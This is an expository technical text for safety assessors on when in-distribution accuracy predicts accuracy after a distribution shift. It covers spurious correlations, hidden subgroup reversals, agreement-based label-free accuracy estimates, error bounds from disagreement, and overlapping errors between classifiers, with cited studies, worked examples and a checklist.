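A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A model can score well on such data by detecting the tube. It will then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

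Relying more on a pattern that holds in distribution but fails under the shift may raise a model's ID accuracy and lower its OOD accuracy. The two accuracies can then be negatively correlated across models. Several large studies had looked for such negative correlations and found none, which suggested that they were mostly a theoretical worry.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found inverse correlations between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17. They started from ten copies of one network that differed only in the random seed of their original training. For each copy, they froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the ten groups, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly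 and lowered OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that made each layer respond to different features. These models covered a wider range and showed a clear falling trend, often after an initial stretch in which both accuracies rose.

When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten groups together but kept only the models trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical band, as an earlier study had reported. A researcher who trains every model to completion and keeps only those with high ID scores cannot discover that a lower-scoring model does better after the shift. This criticism seems right, and it also applies to a company that compares only its finished candidates.

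The reversal on Camelyon17 is clearest among models trained with an unusual penalty. Teney and colleagues also tested models trained by standard methods, without this penalty, on five other datasets and found reversals of varying strength on four. The reversal was clear on one of the four, a set of bird photographs whose typical backgrounds swap between training and test data. On another, yearbook portraits from different periods, the overall trend was positive and a small reversal appeared only among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, which concerns hospital readmissions, the trend was mostly positive. The researchers say they cannot estimate how common reversals are, but they suggest informally that mild shifts tend to give a rising line, larger ones may give scatter or a falling line, and extreme ones leave every model inaccurate.

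They also prove that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature to a model reduces its error on the original data and increases its error on the new data if the feature's behaviour changes enough between the two. This condition matters because many real models probably use some spurious features and still follow a rising linear trend.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong training labels can reverse the usual trend when models rely on spurious features. They added a spurious link between region and label to a set of satellite images, gave each training image a wrong label with probability 0.5, and fine-tuned more than 400 networks under different settings. Among networks that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive with correct labels, and positive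 but weaker for networks that did not fit the noisy labels completely because they were smaller, more strongly regularised or stopped early. On handwritten digits with a spurious colour, the correlation was likewise positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high ones.

A feature that truly indicates the category does not predict a wrong label, so a model can reproduce the wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the input, which the shift then changes. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, a larger training set raised ID accuracy with or without label noise, but with noise it lowered OOD accuracy. The earlier finding that more data of the same kind moves a model up the line therefore does not apply to a model that memorises wrong labels.

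In these experiments, a spurious correlation reversed the trend only when the labels were also noisy, whereas the trend reversed on the bird photographs without added label noise. The most likely explanation is that the shift in the bird photographs is stronger. Their backgrounds reverse between training and test, while in the coloured digits the link between colour and label only weakens. A noise rate of 0.5 is much higher than most developers would tolerate, so the satellite experiment shows one way a reversal can happen but does not suggest that reversals are common.

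Other kinds of detector provide a little evidence. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) tested four detectors of fake satellite-navigation signals in two recording sessions, calibrating each at the attacker's lowest power before raising the power. The detectors with the best original scores lost the most, in perfect rank order. The result is little more than a warning, because it rests on only eight data points and one type of attack.

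### Failures hidden inside a rising line

A close linear fit can hide a reversal if the shifted test set mixes different kinds of cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that looks for subsets of the shifted data on which models with better in-distribution scores do worse.

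1. Train many models on the original data, varying their architecture, starting weights and training settings.
2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record for every shifted example whether each model classifies it correctly.
3. Choose a subset size S and give every shifted example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights step by step to minimise

   correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²,

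   where the correlation, taken across models, is between probit ID accuracy and probit accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term, whose strength is λ, keeps the subset near the chosen size.
4. Measure the correlation on the selected subset again, using models that played no part in the selection.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormal finding, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. But OODSelect found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

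The trend can fall on three-quarters of the images and still rise strongly overall. Suppose a better model loses 2 percentage points on the 55,000 images and gains 20 on the remaining 16,433. Its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points. That average is correct, but it would mislead a doctor whose patients mostly resemble the larger group.

Other datasets contained smaller subsets. The table gives the largest with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, the researchers' threshold for a reversed trend.

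| Shifted data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from another dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife photographs from another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
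| PACS, sketches in place of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search over so many examples could easily turn up flukes or simply collect the hardest images, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several controls. Using separate models in the last step guards against flukes specific to the models that drove the selection. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. Rank correlations, which a few extreme models cannot distort, showed the same pattern. When the researchers selected the X-rays with some architecture families and tested them with others, the reversal weakened but remained.

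The chest X-ray subset also has nearly the same class balance as the full set (39% of its X-rays have no finding, compared with 38%), so the result does not come from better models predicting one class more often. Certain conditions are more common in the subset, and models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity.

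These controls are strong evidence that the reversals are real properties of the data and of this kind of model. The evidence that spurious correlations cause them is weaker, because nobody has identified the pattern responsible in most of the datasets. Wrong labels in the test set may also contribute, since a better model is more likely to give the right answer on a mislabelled image and have it counted as an error. The control with the most misclassified examples does not fully rule this out, though wrong labels could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays.

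Models that match images with text descriptions, used without training on any of these tasks, did not show the reversal, and their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against treating this as robustness, since the training data for such models may have included both test sets or neither. The result still shows that whether a subset reverses the trend depends on the training data and the models, so an assessor cannot assume that the same subset will reverse it for a different kind of classifier.

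Press accounts of the work claim somewhat more than the correlations show. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes the senior researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.3 or −0.6 means that better-scoring models tend to do worse on the subset, but the top model could easily rank somewhere in the middle.

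### Whether the usual test sets contain harmful shifts

Rising lines are surprisingly common if spurious correlations are a serious problem. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025; also at ICLR 2026) attributes this to the test sets. It derives conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that the line disappears when they hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, in the new data the spurious correlation must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. Most of the leading datasets that the 2025 paper examines still show the line. By this argument, they lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test, so a model can pass without being robust to them. The 2025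 paper recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can suddenly break a pattern that held for years.

The best reply to both criticisms is that the rising trend remains true of the data as collected. OODSelect picks its subsets after the fact, using labels from the new environment to search for images that reverse the trend. A hospital cannot tell from an incoming X-ray whether it belongs to such a subset. If next year's patients arrive in the same mix as the test set, the trend line will predict average accuracy correctly, and the better-scoring model will still make fewer mistakes in total. Some researchers go further and argue that a correlation that keeps working in aggregate should not count as spurious. Similarly, the lack of a reversal in the satellite benchmark does not make it defective for someone who has to classify next year's satellite images.

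I find this reply convincing for forecasts of average accuracy but inadequate for safety. The mix of cases can change, for example when a system moves from a specialist clinic to an emergency department, and the line changes with it. Safety cases also depend on particular dangerous inputs, which may be a small part of the average. A published line is poor evidence that a different site will have no harmful reversal, though it is good evidence about the shift on which it was measured.

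### Lines produced by models that always give the same answer

A high R² can also be an artefact. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from census records whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, using California for training and other places, including Puerto Rico, for testing. They first used language models to turn each record into an embedding, a list of numbers. With one of these language models, 34 of 96 versions of a small neural network gave the same answer for all or nearly all people in both California and Puerto Rico.

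A collapsed model gives everyone the same answer, so its accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. The collapsed models therefore all land on the same point in the plot, which can raise R² even when the working models show no trend. Because most people in Puerto Rico earned less than the threshold, the collapsed models were also among the most accurate there. A detector that never raises an alarm would look accurate for the same reason wherever danger is rare. Plotting macro F1 as well as accuracy helped expose the problem but did not remove the false correlation, so Mattioli and colleagues also counted how often each model gave each answer.

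### Why a broken line does not restore independence

Average accuracies do not show whether models make errors on the same inputs, so models may still fail together after a shift in which their accuracies no longer move together. Nor does a linear trend imply that errors overlap more than they would by chance. In the Gaussian model, two linear classifiers with perpendicular weight vectors lie on the same line, yet they make errors independently both before and after the shift.

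A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is worse for redundancy than no clear correlation. If a spurious pattern causes the negative correlation, an engineer who picks the two models with the highest ID accuracy is likely to pick two that rely on that pattern. Both will then tend to fail on the cases where the pattern doesn't hold.

The numbers in this chest tube example are invented. At the training hospital, 95% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. A detector that relies on the tube misses 1% of the patients with a tube and 50% of those without one. Another detector relies on the lung instead of the tube and misses 5% of both groups. In an emergency department, only 10% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. The example uses the generous assumption that any two detectors err independently within each group.

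| Detectors | Missed at the training hospital | Missed in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| One tube detector | 3.45% | 45.1% |
| One lung detector | 5% | 5% |
| Two tube detectors, both miss | 1.26% | 22.5% |
| One tube and one lung detector, both miss | 0.17% | 2.3% |

Replacing one of the two tube detectors with the lung detector cuts joint misses in the emergency department by a factor of ten, even though the lung detector has the worst score of the three at the training hospital and would be dropped first on that basis. The two tube detectors together miss 22.5% of cases there, while multiplying their original miss rates would have predicted 0.12%.

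### A checklist for the assessor

Before using a line to predict accuracy in a new environment, the assessor can work through these checks.

1. List the patterns that could predict the label in the training data and change at the new site, such as a treatment device, a scanner marking, a background or a region. If a strong one is likely to disappear or reverse, do not use the line without labelled data from the new site.
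2. Ask whether anyone may choose inputs in order to defeat the classifiers. If so, test against such attacks separately.
3. Compare the covariance of the old and new inputs, and treat a marked change in its shape as a warning.
4. Fit the line to models with the same kind of pretraining as the candidates. Include different seeds, lengths of training and weaker-scoring models, and plot the stages of each training run separately.
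5. Count how often each model gives each answer, and remove models that nearly always give the same one. Repeat the plot for the error that matters, usually misses or false alarms.
6. Look at the spread of OOD results among models whose ID scores resemble the candidates' scores, and do not rely on R² alone.
7. Count the independent patients, slides, cameras or locations in both test sets. Thousands of images from one source may amount to very few independent tests.
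8. Plot the trend separately for each group of cases with serious consequences. With enough models and labels, run OODSelect and check its subsets on models that it did not use.
9. Estimate how many training labels are wrong. If the models reproduce nearly all of them, compare versions from earlier in training.
10. If labels from the new site are unavailable, use the agreement between models as a partial check, which the next section describes. If the line fails any of these tests, measure each classifier's error rate directly on labelled data from the new site, and make no assumption about how far the errors overlap.

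## Estimating shifted accuracy without labels: agreement on the line

Deployed models receive many inputs, but few of them come with correct answers. A hospital with a new scanner may collect thousands of images in a week, but pathologists need far longer to label enough of them to measure each classifier's accuracy. Researchers need those labels to fit the accuracy line and to check whether accuracy follows a line at all, but they can compare the classifiers' answers with one another without any labels.

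Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. When two models disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 20% of inputs has an average error rate of at least 10%. Disagreement does not set a matching upper limit, because two models that agree may both be wrong. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore depends on a regularity that researchers found by experiment.

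### Three properties of agreement

Baek and colleagues measured accuracy and agreement for hundreds of independently trained neural networks on more than 20 shifts. They plotted each model's ID and OOD accuracy as one point and each pair's ID and OOD agreement as another, with probit-transformed axes. Three properties make up what they call agreement on the line:

1. When accuracy closely follows a line (R² of at least 0.95), agreement does too.
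2. The two lines then have almost the same slope and bias.
3. When accuracy follows a line only weakly (R² of 0.75 or less), agreement also follows one only weakly.

| Shift | Accuracy: slope, bias | Agreement: slope, bias | R² for accuracy, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.998, 0.995 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997, 0.993 |
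| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999, 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 0.995, 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 0.974, 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999, 0.996 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.738, 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263, 0.226 |

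The match is very close for the satellite images, and both lines fit badly on Camelyon17. To test whether the slopes match, the team drew 1,000 random subsets of ten models and calculated the difference between the slopes in each. Among the six shifts with strong fits, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a significant difference, with the accuracy slope lower by 0.030 to 0.120. However, subsets of ten models give wide intervals, so the other five results don't exclude small differences.

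For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the accuracy line for CIFAR-10.2 gives an OOD accuracy of 83.5%, while the agreement line gives 87.6%. In all six well-fitted shifts, the agreement line lies above the accuracy line for any ID accuracy over about 62%. An assessor who substitutes the agreement line for the accuracy line will therefore tend to overestimate OOD accuracy in this range, even where the method works well.

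The slopes also matched only for neural networks. On CIFAR-10 with fog, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and linear models followed the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes and biases. Baek and colleagues compared these models only within their own families, so they did not test mixed pairs such as a neural network and a random forest.

The result holds for a surprisingly wide range of neural networks. Earlier researchers had found that when two copies of a network are trained with different random seeds, their agreement rate on ID data is often about equal to their accuracy. Agreement between networks of different designs, or between stages of one training run, generally doesn't equal their accuracy, but it still falls on the line. Even pairs of inaccurate networks follow the line, so the match doesn't simply reflect good models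 agreeing on right answers.

### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two algorithms. The simpler one, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled ID data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the ID data and on unlabelled OOD data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a straight line through the pairs, which gives a slope a and a bias b.
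4. Convert each model's ID accuracy into an estimated OOD accuracy, using a and b in place of the accuracy line's slope and bias.

Suppose three networks, A, B and C, produce these invented results:

| Pair | ID agreement | Probit | OOD agreement | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 94% | 1.555 | 85.2% | 1.044 |
| A and C | 90% | 1.282 | 79.5% | 0.825 |
| B and C | 86% | 1.080 | 74.7% | 0.664 |

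The line through the three pairs has a slope of 0.8 and a bias of −0.2. If A has an ID accuracy of 95%, its probit is 1.645, and the line gives 0.8 × 1.645 − 0.2 = 1.116. Φ(1.116) is 0.868, so A's estimated OOD accuracy is about 87%. For B, with 92% ID accuracy, the estimate is 82%, and for C, with 88%, it is 77%.

ALine-S uses OOD agreement only to fit the line. ALine-D also uses each pair's own OOD agreement. If accuracy and agreement lie on the same line, then for any pair of models h and h′

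½ [Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a × {½ [Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}.

The assessor can calculate the right side of the equation without OOD labels. The left side contains two unknowns, the OOD accuracies of the two models. Two models give only one equation, which is too few to solve for both unknowns, but three models form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the algorithm uses least squares to find the estimates that best fit them.

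When every pair lies exactly on the line, the two algorithms give the same answer. If, in a larger collection, every pair containing C lies 0.05 below the line on the probit scale and all other pairs lie on it, ALine-D lowers C's probit by 0.10, which reduces its estimated accuracy from 77% to 74%. ALine-D gives a lower estimate to a model that disagrees with the others unusually often, which is sensible if the extra disagreements are mistakes. But it would also lower the estimate for a model that avoids an error all the others share, even though an engineer would most want that model as a backup.

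### Accuracy of the estimates

The usual alternatives rely on a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID inputs above it equals the model's ID accuracy. It then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs above the same threshold. Baek and colleagues also tested raw agreement, which uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points.

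| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

ALine-D was usually the best of these methods, but on most shifts where accuracy followed a line, it was at best slightly more accurate than ATC. An exception was RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, where ALine-D's average error was 0.27 points and ATC's was 2.97. ALine-D also did better on models with low OOD accuracy, for which ATC's estimates were often poor. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, ALine-D beat ATC by a wide margin even though its underlying assumption fails there. Nobody has a good explanation for this, so it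 is a weak reason to trust ALine-D on other shifts where accuracy doesn't follow a line.

An average error of 1.30 points is impressive for a method that needs no new labels. But the average is the wrong summary for a safety case, because an assessor needs to know how wrong the estimate could be for the particular models in use, and in which direction.

Most operators don't have hundreds of models, but they can save copies of one network as it trains. Baek and colleagues saved a copy of one network after every five passes through the CIFAR-10 data and a copy of another after every pass through ImageNet. Using only agreement between these copies, ALine-D estimated OOD accuracy with an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points on ImageNet-V2. A team with only two or three finished classifiers can therefore use the method.

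Even with newer estimators, it is still unclear which approach is best. *ALSA* (2025) estimates accuracy from a model's raw output scores. One variant had an average error of 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 4.59 for ATC. But ATC did better on CIFAR-10.1, another remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, with an error of 1.27 points compared with 2.83 for the same ALSA variant.

### Why disagreement can follow a line

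In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) explain disagreement on the line for a simplified kind of network called a random-features model. This network has two layers, and training adjusts only the second, leaving the first with its random starting weights. The models predict a number instead of a category, so the researchers define disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions.

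Suppose two such models learn from the same n examples, and each has N random features, where N is larger than n. Without regularisation, and as the number of examples, features and input dimensions all grow in proportion, their result simplifies to

disagreement in an environment = n/(N − n) × C × g.

C is the same in both environments, while g depends on how the inputs vary in each one. Making the models wider, by increasing N, shrinks disagreement in both environments by the same factor. Plotting OOD disagreement against ID disagreement for models of different widths therefore gives a straight line through the origin with slope g(OOD)/g(ID).

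The result depends on how the two models differ. If they have different random weights and separate training samples, there is still a line, but it need not pass through the origin. If they have the same random weights and different training samples, there is no line. With regularisation, the line is only approximate.

In this theory, the lines for prediction error and disagreement have the same slope but can have different intercepts. An assessor who used the disagreement line to estimate error could be wrong by the same amount on every model, and no amount of unlabelled data would correct this. The theory supports the matching slopes that Baek and colleagues found, but not the matching intercepts.

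Disagreement also doesn't depend on labels, so if the shift changes which answer is correct for a given input, the error line can disappear while the disagreement line remains. Lee and colleagues trained random-features models on clean images from a smaller version of ImageNet and tested them on artificially corrupted ones. They also trained models on one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them on another. In both cases disagreement was linear but error showed no clear linear trend. This conflicts with the third property, that agreement is not linear when accuracy is not. Fully trained networks may behave better than random-features models, but a linear trend in agreement does not prove that accuracy also follows one.

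### Fine-tuned foundation models

The original agreement experiments used networks trained at length on the task itself. Many current classifiers instead come from briefly fine-tuning one foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks. These copies may stay so similar that they make the same mistakes after a shift.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) tested three ways of making the copies differ: giving the final layer, or head, different random starting weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random subset. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, agreement still followed a strong linear trend, but close to the diagonal, because the copies kept agreeing on the shifted data while their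 accuracy fell.

The effect on the estimates was large. The researchers report error as a percentage of the true accuracy, so a 10% error on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 percentage points. For classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, ALine-D's average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14.6% with random heads, 37.0% with shuffled data and 35.9% with different subsets. The differences were smaller when fine-tuning changed the whole network.

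These results show that the method's built-in check is incomplete without labels. An assessor can see whether agreement is linear, but not whether its slope matches the accuracy slope. The copies trained on shuffled data show linear agreement and still give badly inflated accuracy estimates. The researchers needed the labels to tell which kind of variation worked.

A strong fit is still necessary, and the cut-off has to be strict. Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. On one of these, CIFAR-100 with glass blur, agreement had an R² of 0.93 and ALine-S had an average error of 63%, compared with 25% for ATC. ATC was generally better on the excluded shifts, so the advantage over ATC that Baek and colleagues found on poorly fitted shifts did not hold for these models.

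On the remaining shifts, the estimates were often very good for language tasks. The team combined copies of several base models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and found that they all followed the same line. When the passages in a question-answering test came from Reddit instead of Wikipedia, the estimation error was 3.5% for ALine-S and 19.1% for ATC. For images, ATC was more accurate on ImageNet-V2 (3.0% error, against 8.4% for ALine-S), while ALine-S was more accurate on the satellite images (7.3%, against 12.2% for ATC).

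The CLIP results also weaken the claim that matching lines occur only with neural networks. Linear classifiers trained on CLIP's output produced matching lines, whereas linear models trained directly on pixels did not. The representation a classifier uses may matter more than the type of classifier.

The method failed for models used without fine-tuning. Among saved copies of OLMo 7B, a language model, both accuracy and agreement had only weak linear trends. All these models are small and old by today's standards, and much current use involves prompting a general model without fine-tuning it. An assessor has little evidence that agreement on the line holds in that setting.

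### When models agree on wrong answers

The main danger is that the method infers accuracy from agreement. Suppose several tumour detectors are each 95% accurate at the original hospital, and every pair agrees on 94% of images. A new scanner adds a mark that all the detectors treat as a sign of healthy tissue. Each detector is now wrong on 30% of images, but mostly on the same ones, so every pair still agrees on 94%. ALine-S therefore estimates that accuracy is still 95%, when it is 70%.

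The error in the estimate matters more when a second detector is used as a backup than when one detector is used alone. With only two possible answers, these figures mean that any two detectors are both wrong on 27% of images. An assessor who took the estimated 5% error rate and assumed independence would expect both to be wrong on only 0.25%. Without labels, the assessor can't tell whether two classifiers agree often because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds almost no protection.

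A few labels can be enough to detect such a large failure. A detector with 95% accuracy should get 47 or 48 out of 50 randomly chosen images from the new scanner right, and one with 70% accuracy should get about 35. But 50 labels would be too few to reveal the four-point gap on CIFAR-10.2.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an independent test, compared ten label-free methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method on each dataset by the rank correlation between the models' estimated and true accuracies. The method based on agreement on the line had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 datasets, more datasets than any other method, but it failed badly on several others.

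| Shifted data | Agreement on the line | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.991 | 0.951 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.859 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.807 | 0.780 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 |
| Waterbirds, water birds photographed on land | 0.473 | 0.219 |
| CelebA, hair colour of blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of ill women | −0.530 | 0.052 |
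| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 |

The CheXpert result is especially worrying. Every patient in that test group is ill, so a model's accuracy is the share of illnesses it detects. The negative correlation means that models with higher estimated accuracy tended to miss more ill women. An assessor who used agreement to choose a detector for this group would probably have chosen one of the worse ones.

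Spurious correlations are the likely cause of the failures in Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. In the CelebA training data, most blond people are women, and models confidently misclassify blond men as not blond. To test this explanation, Yu and colleagues repeated the estimates on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, separately for each category of object. Each estimate again covered only a subgroup, but without a strong spurious correlation built in. The agreement method's rank correlations stayed between 0.68 and 0.92, so small or unusual groups alone do not explain the failures.

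Switching to another label-free method doesn't solve the problem. One such method, which compares the mix of predicted answers with the mix of labels in the original data, had a rank correlation of 0.796 on Camelyon17 but −0.786 on CheXpert. An assessor would need labels to find out which method suits a new site.

Language models may be becoming more alike in ways that have little to do with accuracy. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares models' readings of text with those of people. Human readers have an agreement score of 0.040 with one another, compared with 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. No model's agreement with human readers is clearly above 0.040. Newer models do agree with people more than older ones did, so the rise in agreement between models does not come only from shared mistakes. But the 2026 models' score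 with one another is more than four times the human score, so agreement between models does not measure how well they match human judgement.

### Adapting the models to the new data

When the line is missing, an operator can sometimes restore it with test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model using unlabelled inputs from the new environment. One such method, TENT, adjusts a few of the network's internal scaling parameters to make its answers on those inputs more confident.

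*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptation greatly strengthened both the accuracy line and the agreement line. On Camelyon17, the R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, a shift that breaks the usual line, the average error of the agreement-based estimates fell from 11.99 to 2.34 percentage points.

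Adaptation seems to work by simplifying the shift inside the network. The team compared the features that reach the network's last layer on ordinary and noisy CIFAR-10 images. Before adaptation, the average features of each class pointed in noticeably different directions in the two sets, with a cosine similarity of 0.69, where 1 means the same direction. TENT raised this to 0.99, and the similarity of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. The remaining difference was mostly one of scale, and the Gaussian theory guarantees an accuracy line when the shift only changes scale. That theory predicted a slope of 0.753 for the adapted models, close to the measured 0.778.

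This is good evidence about why the accuracy line returns, but it doesn't explain why the agreement line should match it. The estimates also apply only to the adapted models, so a team that adapts its classifiers to estimate their accuracy has to deploy the adapted versions. Any earlier measurement of how the classifiers' errors overlap may no longer hold, because adapting them all to the same inputs by the same method could plausibly make them more alike. The team would need to measure the overlap again.

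### Bounding the error

For a safety decision, underestimating accuracy is usually less harmful than overestimating it. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) tested four confidence-based methods and found that they usually overestimated accuracy, and that the overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. For models trained without a technique that deliberately makes old and new data look alike, ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The comparison did not include ALine.

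Their alternative looks for the most damaging disagreement that a simple classifier can produce. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on OOD data. The bound is

OOD error ≤ ID error + (OOD disagreement − ID disagreement) + sampling allowance.

Suppose a classifier has an ID error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of ID inputs and 22% of OOD inputs. The ID error plus the 18-point increase in disagreement is 23%. With 10,000 inputs from each source and 99% confidence, the sampling allowance is 3.4 points, so the bound on OOD error is about 26%.

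The bound's one assumption is that, after the shift, the classifier disagrees with the correct labels no more than it disagrees with the critic. This is more cautious than assuming that disagreement among ordinary models reveals their errors, because the critic is built to disagree. In the tumour example, a critic might learn a simple rule that fits the old images and contradicts the detectors wherever the scanner mark appears, even though the detectors all agree with one another.

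In the experiments, the most cautious version of the bound held in every case but was on average 28 percentage points away from the true accuracy. A tighter version held in 98.9% of cases, with an average gap of 15 points. For models trained to make the old and new data look alike, the tighter version held in only 75% of cases, because that training suppresses the disagreements the critic needs to find.

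The critic must also come close to the largest possible disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the surrogate loss used to train the critic can underestimate that maximum. The error bound then looks tighter but may be lower than the true error, so assessors who report the bound should also report how hard the team tried to maximize the critic's disagreement.

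## Checking whether different models err on the same inputs

Researchers can use labelled inputs to count how often two classifiers are wrong on the same input. They have made this count, or a similar measurement, for many image classifiers and language models, and have mostly found more overlap than expected by chance.

### Independent errors on a single accuracy line

In the Gaussian task that Miller and colleagues use to explain the accuracy line, two classifiers can lie on the same line and still err independently. Suppose one linear classifier uses only the first half of each input's coordinates and another uses only the second half. Within a class, the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the classifiers' errors are independent too. Each classifier has the same error rate in both classes. If the two classifiers' rates are e₁ and e₂, both are wrong on a share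 e₁ × e₂ of each class, and therefore of all inputs.

The shift leaves the noise in the two halves of the input unrelated, so the two classifiers' errors stay independent. Neither classifier's weights depend on the shift, so if the inputs have enough dimensions, both classifiers' accuracies fall along the same line.

Their agreement does not follow that line. With two classes, the classifiers give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong:

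agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂.

The table applies this formula to two equally accurate classifiers when the accuracy line has a slope of 0.7 and no bias.

| Accuracy of each, before and after | Agreement before | Agreement after, with independent errors | Agreement after, if it followed the accuracy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 72.2% | 68.0% | 59.9% | 62.8% |
| 95%, 87.5% | 90.5% | 78.2% | 82.1% |
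| 99%, 94.8% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 92.5% |

In every row, independent errors put agreement below the accuracy line. For the pair in the middle row to reach 82.1% agreement after the shift, both classifiers would have to be wrong on 3.5% of inputs instead of the 1.6% that independence gives. Baek and colleagues found that the agreement and accuracy lines match for neural networks, which is evidence of overlapping errors that the accuracy line alone does not provide.

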